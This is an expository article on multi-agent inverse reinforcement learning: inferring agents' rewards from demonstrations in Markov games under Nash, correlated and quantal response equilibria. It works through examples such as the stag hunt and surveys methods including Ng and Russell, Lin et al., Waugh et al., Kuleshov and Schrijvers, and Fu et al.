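# Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Markov Games

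## Markov games and the problem of inferring rewards

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the goals of several interacting agents from a record of their behaviour. This record, called the demonstrations, lists the states the agents passed through and the actions they took. The task is to find a reward function for each agent that makes sense of its behaviour as an attempt to collect as much reward as possible over time. A reward function assigns a number to every state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, finding good behaviour from a known reward.

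Interaction between agents makes their rewards harder to infer. A driver who slows at a junction may be in no hurry, or may be in a hurry but expect the other car to push through. The slowing looks the same in both cases, so any conclusion about the driver's aims depends on an assumption about how drivers respond to one another.

Inferred rewards can help predict how agents will behave when conditions change. A wildlife agency planning ranger patrols needs to know how poachers will react to a patrol it has not yet tried, and records of their reactions to old patrols are not enough to determine that. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, evaluate a method on this anti-poaching problem and name cybersecurity, autonomous driving and online markets as other domains where agents' incentives are unknown. Neuroscientists, who already look for signals of value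 in the brain, can compare an inferred reward with neural recordings moment by moment. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, applied their method to recorded trajectories of animals foraging together and inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, though they claim only that these rewards are compatible with the behaviour, not that they are the true ones. Engineers would like to avoid writing rewards by hand for several artificial agents at once. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward learned from experts can also be used in a new environment, which is an advantage over copying the experts' behaviour.

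*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, introduced the problem in 2010 with a simulated road network of four intersections. An agent at each intersection chose which of four traffic streams got the green light. The expert was a set of hand-written rules that gave priority to highway traffic at the two intersections near the highway, and about 15,000 recorded state-action pairs per agent served as demonstrations. Each intersection had 81 states, so the four together had about 40 million. The team therefore inferred a reward for each intersection separately and had a central controller optimise the combination. The learned controller agreed with the expert in more states as the number of examples grew to about 8,000. Beyond that, agreement fell, which the team attributes to the controller having become better than the expert.

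In this first formulation, Natarajan and colleagues assume a central mediator that picks all the actions to maximise a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, so the four signals act as a single decision maker and do not act strategically towards one another. Later work mostly drops the mediator and assumes that the agents are in some kind of equilibrium.

### Inferring the reward of one agent

The single-agent problem already contains much of the trouble. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent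 can expect from there on under its policy, and the action value is the same total when the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher value in any state. In each state, an optimal policy assigns positive probability only to actions with the highest action value.

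In 2000 Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Suppose that the reward depends on the state alone and, after relabelling the actions where necessary, that the observed policy takes action $a_1$ everywhere. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. Lecture slides by Oh, also titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the derivation. The immediate reward is the same whatever the agent does, so $a_1$ is optimal exactly when it leads to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to: $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every state. The value satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$. Solving for $V$ and substituting gives

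$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Everything here except $R$ is observable, so the policy confines the reward to the solutions of a list of linear inequalities.

A constant reward always satisfies these inequalities. If every state has reward $c$, every state has value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so each inequality holds with equality and every policy is optimal. A constant reward therefore fits any record of behaviour, even that of an agent with definite aims. Ng and Russell call the existence of a large set of fitting rewards "degeneracy". They deal with it by preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, which turns the search into a linear programme. This is a reasonable tie-break, but it is the researcher's choice, and the demonstrations give no reason to prefer a reward with a wide margin over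 one with a narrow margin.

More data does not resolve the ambiguity either. Longer recordings give a more precise estimate of the policy, but many rewards are compatible with the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, an observation they trace to Russell (1998).

One family of alternatives deserves its own name because it reappears whenever states follow one another. Potential shaping takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

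$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose a walker has $\gamma = 0.9$, and potential-based shaping gives a café on the route a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0. Entering the café adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 5, which discounts to 4.5, so the detour adds nothing in total. Staying inside subtracts 0.5 per step, which also discounts to a total of 4.5 if the walker never leaves. Over any infinite path, the discounted shaping terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence. The value of each state and of every action in it drops by that state's potential, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. But someone who took the shaped reward at face value would conclude that the walker likes cafés.

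In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) extended the single-agent result to several agents. They credit the original result to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Each agent may have its own potential, and the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria (defined below) as the original. They also proved a converse: a bonus that depends on the two states but does not have this form changes the equilibria of at least one game. Other changes can still be harmless in a particular game, as some are in the stag hunt below.

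### Several agents at once

A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, extends the decision process to $n$ agents. All of them see the state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. Their joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determines the odds of the next state, $P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})$, and each agent $i$ collects its own reward $R_i(s,\mathbf{a})$. A joint policy $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ lists one policy per agent, and the agents randomise independently. It is common to write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. Values and action values carry over with an index for the agent:

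$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}R_i(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q_i^{\pi}(s,\mathbf{a})=R_i(s,\mathbf{a})+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})\,V_i^{\pi}(s').$$

Each agent's value now depends on everybody's policy, so "the best policy" has no meaning until one says what the others do. If their policies stay fixed, however, agent $i$ is back in an ordinary Markov decision process, the induced decision problem. Its rewards and transitions are averages over the others' actions:

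$$\bar R_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad \bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

An optimal policy in this problem is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that the reduction is exact for fixed opponents and fails while they are still learning, because the rewards and transitions then change from one episode to the next. The averaging also makes $R_i$ harder to infer, because agent $i$'s behaviour depends on $R_i$ only through the average $\bar R_i$, and different reward functions can have the same average.

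A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent is already playing a best response. For every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)\;\ge\;V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s).$$

Few joint policies estimated from data or produced by an algorithm meet this condition exactly, so researchers measure how far they miss it. The Nash gap is the most that any one agent could gain by deviating alone:

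$$\max_i\;\max_{\pi_i'}\;\Big[V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}-V_i^{\pi}\Big].$$

It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Bergerault and colleagues mention that some authors add up the agents' possible gains instead of taking the largest. This sum is zero exactly when the largest gain is zero.

Freihaut and Ramponi define the inference problem by a Markov game without its rewards and a joint policy that is a Nash equilibrium of the complete game. The task is to find rewards under which this policy is a Nash equilibrium, and the set of all such rewards is the feasible reward set. An assumption about how the agents' policies fit together is called a solution concept, and other solution concepts can be used in place of Nash equilibrium.

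### A stag hunt

Two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to go after a stag or a hare. It takes both of them to bring down a stag, while one hunter can catch a hare alone. The table gives the rewards, with the row hunter's first.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a Markov game with one state and a single round, so values and rewards coincide. For one hunter, let $x$ be the gain from choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and $y$ the same gain when the other hunts hare:

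$$x=4-3=1,\qquad y=0-2=-2.$$

If the other hunts stag with probability $q$, the expected gain from stag is

$$q\,x+(1-q)\,y=3q-2,$$

and the hunter prefers stag when this is positive and hare when it is negative. The four rewards enter the decision only through $x$ and $y$.

Two different hunters can therefore act identically. Suppose a second hunter gets 1 from a shared stag, loses 2 by chasing a stag alone, and gets 0 from a hare whatever the other does. This hunter also has $x=1$ and $y=-2$. But when hunting hares, the hunter in the table is better off if the other goes for the stag (3 against 2), while the second hunter gets 0 either way. Neither hunter's choices reveal this difference, whoever the partner is. Potential shaping does not account for it, because with one state the potential takes a single value, and shaping can only add the same constant to every reward. The extra freedom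 comes from the interaction, since adding any amount that depends only on the other's action leaves both $x$ and $y$ unchanged.

The signs of the two numbers determine what kind of game the hunters are in, so an inferred reward with one sign wrong describes a different kind of game. With $x$ positive and $y$ negative, each wants to match the other. Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The gains from cooperating are $-2$ and $-1$, so defection is better whatever the other player does. In his game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The gain from swerving is $-1$ if the other swerves and $+2$ if the other goes straight, so each player wants to do the opposite of the other.

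The equilibria of the stag hunt follow from the expression $3q-2$. When $q$ is above $2/3$, stag is the only best response, and below $2/3$ hare is. If one hunter is certain to go for the stag, the other should do so as well, and with both doing so neither gains by switching. The same reasoning makes hare for both an equilibrium. A hunter randomises only when indifferent, which requires the other to choose stag with probability exactly

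$$q=\frac{-y}{x-y}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The other hunter is then randomising too, which requires the first to choose stag with the same probability. So in the third and last Nash equilibrium, both hunters choose stag with probability $2/3$. In this equilibrium, each hunter's payoffs determine the other's probability of choosing stag, not their own.

The three equilibria are worth 4, 2 and $8/3$ to each hunter. In the mixed equilibrium, the hunters choose different animals $4/9$ of the time. When one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter could gain 2 by switching and the hare hunter could gain 1, so the Nash gap is 2. If both hunt stag nine times in ten, either could gain only 0.07 by always hunting stag, so the gap is 0.07.

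### Shared signals and noisy choices

Nash equilibrium requires the agents to randomise independently and to respond without error. Correlated equilibrium, an idea due to Aumann in 1974, relaxes the independence. A mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution $\sigma$ and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by responding to any instruction with a different action. In a game with a single state, this means that for every agent $i$ and every rule $\phi$ that replaces the recommended action with another,

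$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\sigma}\big[R_i(\phi(a_i),a_{-i})\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\sigma}\big[R_i(\mathbf{a})\big].$$

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition. So does a coin toss that tells both hunters to hunt stag on heads and hares on tails. A hunter told "stag" knows the other was told the same, and would lose 1 by disobeying. A hunter told "hare" would lose 2. Each hunter gets 3 on average, less than if both always hunted stag, but a shared signal can also do better than independent play. In a game of chicken, Garrido-Merchán finds a correlated equilibrium with a total payoff of 10.5, compared with 9.33 for the best Nash equilibrium.

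A quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, gives up errorless choice instead. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed it in 1995. Each agent picks better actions more often, but not always, and the others' play to which it responds is just as noisy. In the usual logit form,

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\bar Q_i(s,a_i)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\!\big(\bar Q_i(s,a_i')/\lambda\big)},\qquad \bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

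for all agents at once. The temperature $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise: near zero the agent almost always takes the best action, and at high values it acts almost at random. (Garrido-Merchán, like much of the game-theory literature, uses the same letter for the inverse of this quantity.) When the game has several states, $Q_i$ also counts a bonus, proportional to $\lambda$, for randomness in the agent's own later choices.

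In the stag hunt each hunter's chance of choosing stag rises with the other's, which forces the two chances to be equal at any QRE. The common probability $p$ solves

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3p-2)/\lambda}}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the only solution is about 0.20. Hare is the safer choice against an unpredictable partner, so noise makes both hunters favour it. Freihaut and Ramponi treat the QRE as unique, and use it for inference partly because uniqueness removes any doubt about which equilibrium the agents are playing. In this game the QRE is unique whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.75, since the right-hand side is then too flat to meet the line $p$ more than once. With less noise, uniqueness can fail. At $\lambda=0.25$ there are three solutions, at roughly 0.0003, 0.77 and 0.98, and as $\lambda$ falls towards zero they approach the three Nash equilibria. Two pairs of hunters with the same rewards and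 the same temperature could thus leave very different records, with one pair almost never hunting stag and the other almost always doing so.

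## What each equilibrium concept implies about rewards

An observer who knows the agents' joint policy and assumes a solution concept can test any candidate reward by checking whether the policy satisfies the concept under that reward. For Nash and correlated equilibrium, this means checking a set of linear inequalities in the reward.

### Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium requires agent $i$'s policy to be optimal in its induced decision problem, which holds exactly when no single action in any state is worth more than the policy itself. So for every state $s$ and action $a_i$,

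$$V_i^{\pi}(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

To see that this is linear in the reward, stack the values $R_i(s,\mathbf a)$ for all states and joint actions into one vector $r_i$. Let $B_\pi$ be the matrix that averages such a vector over the joint actions that $\pi$ selects in each state. Let $P$ hold the transition probabilities for each state and joint action, and $G_\pi$ the state-to-state probabilities under $\pi$. Then

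$$V_i^{\pi}=(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi r_i,\qquad Q_i^{\pi}=r_i+\gamma P V_i^{\pi}=D_\pi r_i,\qquad D_\pi=I+\gamma P(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi .$$

Finally, let $B_{\pi|a_i}$ do the same averaging when agent $i$ always plays $a_i$ and the others keep to $\pi$. The equilibrium condition becomes

$$(B_\pi-B_{\pi|a_i})\,D_\pi\,r_i\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action } a_i .$$

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) derives this form for two players. The coefficients of $r_i$ depend only on the observed policy and the known transitions, so the inequalities are linear in the unknown reward. Finding an equilibrium from known rewards is harder because the unknown policies of different agents multiply one another. The inequalities for agent $i$ contain no other agent's reward, so they can be solved separately for each agent.

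With $N$ states and $M$ actions for each of two agents, an agent has $NM$ inequalities but $NM^2$ unknown rewards. In the stag hunt, that makes two inequalities for four rewards. If both hunters always hunt stag, we can conclude only that $x\ge 0$, meaning stag is at least as good as hare when the other hunts stag. We learn nothing about $y$, the gain from stag when the other hunts hare. If both always hunt hare, we can conclude only that $y\le 0$.

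Both hunters are indifferent in the mixed equilibrium, so it gives an equation instead, $2x+y=0$. The true values $x=1$ and $y=-2$ satisfy this, but so do $x=-1$ and $y=2$, which are the gains from swerving in the game of chicken described earlier. So even an observer with a perfect record of this equilibrium cannot tell a stag hunt from a game of chicken. A later section describes the full set of rewards consistent with the equilibrium.

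### Correlated equilibrium

A correlated equilibrium allows the agents to follow a shared signal, so the observer needs the joint distribution of their actions and not only each agent's own frequencies. For every state, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$, the condition is

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a_i,a_{-i}\mid s)\,\big[Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i,a_{-i})-Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i',a_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

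Substituting $D_\pi r_i$ for $Q_i^{\pi}$ makes this linear in the reward too. In the stag hunt, write $\sigma_{SH}$ for the probability that the row hunter hunts stag and the other hare, and likewise for the other pairs. The row hunter's rewards must satisfy

$$\sigma_{SS}\,x+\sigma_{SH}\,y\ge 0,\qquad \sigma_{HS}\,x+\sigma_{HH}\,y\le 0 .$$

When a coin toss sends both hunters after the same animal, the inequalities become $x\ge0$ and $y\le0$, which constrain the rewards more than a record of either pure equilibrium does. But an observer who wrongly assumes that the hunters randomise independently will see each hunt stag half the time and conclude that a hunter is indifferent when the other hunts stag with probability $1/2$, which means $y=-x$. The true rewards violate this equation. More recordings cannot correct the wrong solution concept, because they would only confirm the half-and-half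 frequencies.

### Regret and maximum entropy

Real agents are rarely in exact equilibrium, and when they are not, trivial rewards such as zero may be the only ones that satisfy the inequalities. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) avoids this problem by requiring the predicted behaviour to be at least as stable as the observed behaviour. It considers single-round games in which each player's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights $w$.

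Regret measures how stable a distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions is. A deviation $f$ replaces one recommended action with another, and its expected regret is what the player would gain on average by adopting it. Let $R^f$ be the matrix that lists, for each joint action, how much $f$ would change each feature. The expected regret under $\sigma$ is then $\sigma^{\top}R^f w$, which is linear in $w$. The regret of $\sigma$ is the largest expected regret over all deviations in a set $\Phi$. If it is zero or less, $\sigma$ is a correlated equilibrium.

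Because the true weights are unknown, Waugh and his coauthors require the predicted distribution $\hat\sigma$ to have no more regret than the observed distribution $\tilde\sigma$ under every possible $w$. They call this strong rationality. Taken literally it is an infinite list of conditions, but they prove it equivalent to a finite one. For each deviation $f$ there must be non-negative weights $\eta^f_g$, adding up to 1, such that

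$$\hat\sigma^{\top}R^{f}=\sum_{g\in\Phi}\eta^{f}_{g}\,\tilde\sigma^{\top}R^{g}.$$

Each regret vector of the prediction must be a weighted average of the regret vectors in the data. If one were not, some $w$ would separate it from all the observed vectors, and the prediction would have more regret than the data under that $w$. The predicted distributions that meet this condition form the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope.

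Usually infinitely many distributions pass. The team picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. Among strongly rational predictions, this choice also has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a score that penalises a forecast for giving low probability to what happens. The solution gives each joint action a probability proportional to

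$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{f\in\Phi} r^{f}(\mathbf a)\cdot w^{f}\Big),$$

where $r^f(\mathbf a)$ is the row of $R^f$ for that joint action, so outcomes with high regret are unlikely. The vectors $w^f$ come out of the optimisation, one per deviation, and a weighted average of them serves as the estimate of the players' utility weights.

The number of observations needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of deviations and features. In an extended version of the work, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) show that it is enough to consider deviations that replace one action with one other. If none of these gains more than $\varepsilon$, then no deviation of any kind gains more than $\varepsilon$ times the number of actions.

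Waugh and colleagues simulated seven drivers who each chose one of four routes home, which gives over 16,000 possible outcomes. The drivers' choices came from an approximate correlated equilibrium in which they cared mostly about time and a little about fuel. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while a direct estimate of the distribution over outcomes needed about 10,000 observations to overtake it. The team then changed the game and predicted the new behaviour without new data. With a highway added, the method's log-loss was 3.09, against 4.18 for a logistic model, about 6.8 for uniform guessing and about 2.7 for the true distribution. These scores all concern behaviour, and the team did not report how close the estimated weights came to the drivers' real ones.

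### Choosing a reward with a prior

Someone who wants the reward itself has to choose among all those that satisfy the inequalities. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, make the choice with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that expresses what the observer believed beforehand. In a two-player zero-sum game one player's reward is the negative of the other's, so there is a single unknown vector $r$, and both players' behaviour constrains it. The prior is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The likelihood is 1 if the observed joint policy is the equilibrium for $r$ and 0 otherwise, on the assumption that each reward has only one equilibrium. The most probable reward then solves

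$$\min_r\ \tfrac12(r-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (B_{\pi|a_1}-B_\pi)D_\pi r\le0,\quad (B_{\pi|a_2}-B_\pi)D_\pi r\ge0$$

for all actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. This is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably. It returns the reward closest to the prior mean among those that make the policy an equilibrium. If the prior mean already satisfies the inequalities, the observations change nothing. A prior centred on zero would therefore return zero, although zero rewards make every policy an equilibrium and so violate the uniqueness assumption.

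The inferred rewards thus depend heavily on the prior, and the team measured how much. Two simulated players played football on a grid of 20 squares, with 800 states. The observer knew the players' exact policies but not where the goals were or how likely each player was to score from each square. The weakest prior mean rewarded a player just for having the ball. The medium one guessed that the goal lay somewhere along the end column and gave some credit for shooting, and the strongest also placed the goal squares correctly. The covariance either treated all rewards as independent or built in the facts that a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's position and that the reward for any other action depends only on the state. After the inference, an agent that planned with the learned rewards played 10,000 rounds against one that knew the true rewards, under a different rule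 for losing the ball.

| Prior mean | Error in shot success, independent | Error in shot success, structured | Wins, independent | Wins, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.454 | 0.067 | 0% | 49.6% |
| Medium | 0.217 | 0.039 | 37.6% | 49.7% |
| Strong | 0.206 | 0.026 | 37.6% | 49.2% |

The win rates count only rounds that somebody won. An agent acting at random won 22.8% of these, more than an agent using the rewards learned from the weakest prior. Knowing how the rewards relate to each other helped far more than having a good guess at their values. In most applications, the observer would be less sure of those relationships than the designers of a simulated game are.

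General-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, raise a further problem because they can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Lin, Adams and Beling address this by assuming a more specific solution concept. They consider five such concepts, all for two-player games.

| Solution concept | What the players are assumed to do | Condition on the rewards |
|---|---|---|
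| Cooperative strategy | Maximise the sum of their values | No joint action has a higher total |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Play a Nash equilibrium in which neither is hurt if the other deviates | Nash inequalities, plus the reverse inequalities for the other player's deviations |
| Coordination equilibrium | Play a Nash equilibrium that gives each its highest possible value | Nash inequalities, plus no joint action is better for either |
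| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | Play the correlated equilibrium with the highest total value | Correlated equilibrium inequalities |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total value | Nash inequalities |

In the stag hunt, hunting stag together is a coordination equilibrium because 4 is the most either hunter can get. Hunting hares is an adversarial equilibrium because a hunter who sticks to hares gets 2 if the other also hunts hares and 3 if the other switches to stag. The concepts also differ in how much can be inferred about the rewards from them. The cooperative condition involves only the sum $r_1+r_2$, so moving reward from one player to the other doesn't affect it, and the prior alone determines how the inferred reward is split between them.

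For the first three concepts, the team uses the same Gaussian prior and quadratic programme as in the zero-sum case. For the two utilitarian concepts, it has no linear condition that singles out the best equilibrium, so it solves a linear programme to find rewards that give the observed policy a high total value and leave little to gain from any better joint action. This favours rewards under which the policy is the best equilibrium but does not guarantee it. The team also states that a utilitarian equilibrium is always unique, but this is false. If both hunters earned 1 whenever they chose the same animal and 0 otherwise, both hunting stag and both hunting hare would be equally good equilibria.

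The team tested four of the methods on two small grid games in which two agents walk to their goals. The utilitarian Nash method recovered the rewards exactly, and the largest normalised error among the four was 0.026. An earlier method that assumes only that the agents play some Nash equilibrium had errors of 0.08 to 0.11, and treating the other player as part of the environment gave errors of 0.06 to 0.41. But each method received a policy computed from its own solution concept, so the results do not show which concept suits agents whose rule of play is unknown. The team also attributes the low errors partly to strong prior information and exact policies. When it substituted random play in one of a game's 72 states, the utilitarian Nash method's error rose from 0 to 0.052, and with ten states replaced it reached 0.116.

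### Many players

Rewards are hard to write down when there are many players. Thirty players with two actions each have over a billion joint actions, and in principle every player has a separate utility for each one. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) studies succinct games, in which a few parameters determine the utilities. In a graphical game, for example, a player's utility depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network. If each player has three neighbours and two actions, 16 numbers specify its utilities.

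Kuleshov and Schrijvers write player $i$'s utilities as $u_i=O_iv_i$, where $v_i$ holds the few unknown parameters and the matrix $O_i$ specifies which of them apply to each joint action. The correlated equilibrium condition is then linear in $v_i$, with one inequality for each pair of the player's actions. The coefficients are hard to compute because each is a sum over exponentially many joint actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that the sums are tractable whenever one can efficiently compute how likely the other players are to produce each relevant outcome. They verify this for common families of games, including graphical games and games played on several small networks at once. The observed equilibrium must also have a compact description. A Nash equilibrium always has one because it consists of one independent strategy per player.

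Under these conditions, and if the observer knows the structure of the game, a linear programme finds consistent utilities in time polynomial in the number of players and actions. Computing a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is intractable even for two players. The linear programme can also combine observations from several games, such as the same commuters on days when different roads are closed.

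When the observer does not know the structure, however, Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that inferring utilities and structure together is NP-hard in general, so no method solves every case efficiently unless P equals NP. For example, if the observer has watched 20 graphical games and has five candidate networks for each, there are about 95 trillion ways to pick one network per game, and the same utilities have to explain all 20 observations. In applications, knowledge of who affects whom therefore has to come from somewhere other than the record of play.

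A polynomial-time algorithm still returns only one of many solutions consistent with the observations. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the all-zero solution by requiring each player's parameters to sum to 1, and suggest preferring parameters with few non-zero entries. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) extends the framework to compute how far apart the consistent games can be.

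### One single-agent problem per player

The Nash inequalities for one agent do not involve the other agents' rewards, so any single-agent inverse reinforcement learning method can be applied to one player at a time. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) develops this into a general procedure. For each player, the procedure fixes the other players' policies as observed and runs a single-agent method on the induced decision problem, without solving the game for an equilibrium.

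Their guarantees require a single-agent method accurate to within $\varepsilon$, meaning that the behaviour it produces earns within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's return under every reward in the class considered. In any Markov game, the observed joint policy is then an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium under the learned rewards, so no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. In single-round games with $n$ players, the behaviour learned from these rewards also has at most $2n\varepsilon$ more regret than the demonstrations under any reward in the class. The proof of this regret bound does not carry over to Markov games, where one player's actions change the states that the others face.

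In Markov games the procedure also needs estimates of the other players' policies, and small errors in these can add a lot to the bound on the return error. If there are $n$ players, each estimate is off by at most $c$ in total variation distance, and no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the bound increases by $2r_{\max}nc/(1-\gamma)^2$. With two players, rewards up to 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=0.01$, the increase is 4, while the largest possible return is 10.

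The learned reward depends on the state and the player's own action but not on the other players' actions. From a record of two hunters who always hunt stag, the method learns a reward that is higher for stag than for hare, whatever the partner does. A hunter following this reward would hunt stag even when alone, for a true loss of 2. Fu and colleagues found the same problem in a game of chicken, using a record in which one driver swerved and the other went straight. The learned reward for the driver who went straight was 0.267 for going straight and $-0.233$ for swerving, regardless of what the other driver did. The recorded behaviour was an exact equilibrium of the learned rewards, but those rewards no longer defined a game of chicken.

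They therefore propose a stricter standard, player-agnostic rationality, as a measure of how well a reward captures the game. A learned reward $\hat R_i$ meets it to within $\varepsilon$ if, for every policy of the other players,

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}\hat R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\pi_i}R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big|<\varepsilon .$$

Here $R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$ is the player's expected return under the true reward. The condition covers opponents that the player has never met, but as written it is a poor test of whether a reward predicts behaviour, because it compares the best achievable payoffs and not the choices that achieve them. The two hunters described earlier make the same choice as each other against every partner, yet they fail the condition because, against a partner who always hunts stag, one can get 4 and the other 1. Swapping the payoffs of stag and hare satisfies the condition exactly,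 even though it reverses every choice.

Their auction experiment tests prediction directly. Four simulated bidders competed for an item, each with a privately known valuation. Fu and colleagues inferred the bidders' average valuations from their bids, and the estimates approached the true values in three types of auction. They then lowered three bidders' average valuations by 1 and measured how much the remaining bidder earned with each kind of learned behaviour.

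| Method | Payoff in original auction | Payoff against new bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with true valuations | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copying the original bids | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Reward learned as a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Reward with valuation as the only unknown | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural-network reward did no better against new bidders than copying the old strategy. The one-parameter reward transferred almost perfectly because Fu and colleagues had built the auction's rules into it, leaving only the valuation to learn.

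Fu and colleagues also tried the method on a Markov game in which one player tries to reach a landmark and the other pushes it away. The maximum regret was 0.067, compared with 0.033 for MA-GAIL, a multi-agent adversarial imitation method, and 41.3 for random play. They call the two methods roughly equal. But the first player's average return was $-6.5$, against $-3.9$ for MA-GAIL and $-3.8$ for the demonstrators, so the learned behaviour did not match the demonstrators' despite the low regret.

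### Solution concepts on the same data

*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares three methods for estimating weights on known features from the same observations of two-player, two-action games. The baseline is a version of inverse correlated equilibrium due to Bestick and colleagues (2013), a linear programme that imposes the equilibrium inequalities on the observed frequencies. The paper's own correlated equilibrium method finds the weights and the equilibrium that make the observations most likely. This is feasible because the set of correlated equilibria in such a game is a polytope with at most five corners, which have exact formulas.

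Their other method assumes that both players repeatedly respond, with noise, to the other's last action. This process settles into a single distribution over joint actions. In the stag hunt at temperature $\lambda=1$, a hunter picks stag with probability 0.73 after seeing the other hunt stag and 0.12 after seeing the other hunt hare. Each ends up hunting stag about 31% of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium at the same temperature, where each hunter responds to the other's probabilities instead of the latest action, the figure is 20%. The two players' long-run actions are independent, so the method cannot reproduce a record like that of the coin toss.

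The first test was a game of chicken with known weights, and the second was an intersection without traffic lights in SUMO, a traffic simulator. In both, the observations came from the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. The table gives the average absolute error in the weights after 2,000 observations.

| Method | Chicken | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse correlated equilibrium (linear programme) | 0.126 | 0.111 |
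| Correlated equilibrium, maximum likelihood | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| Noisy response to the last action | 0.131 | 0.043 |
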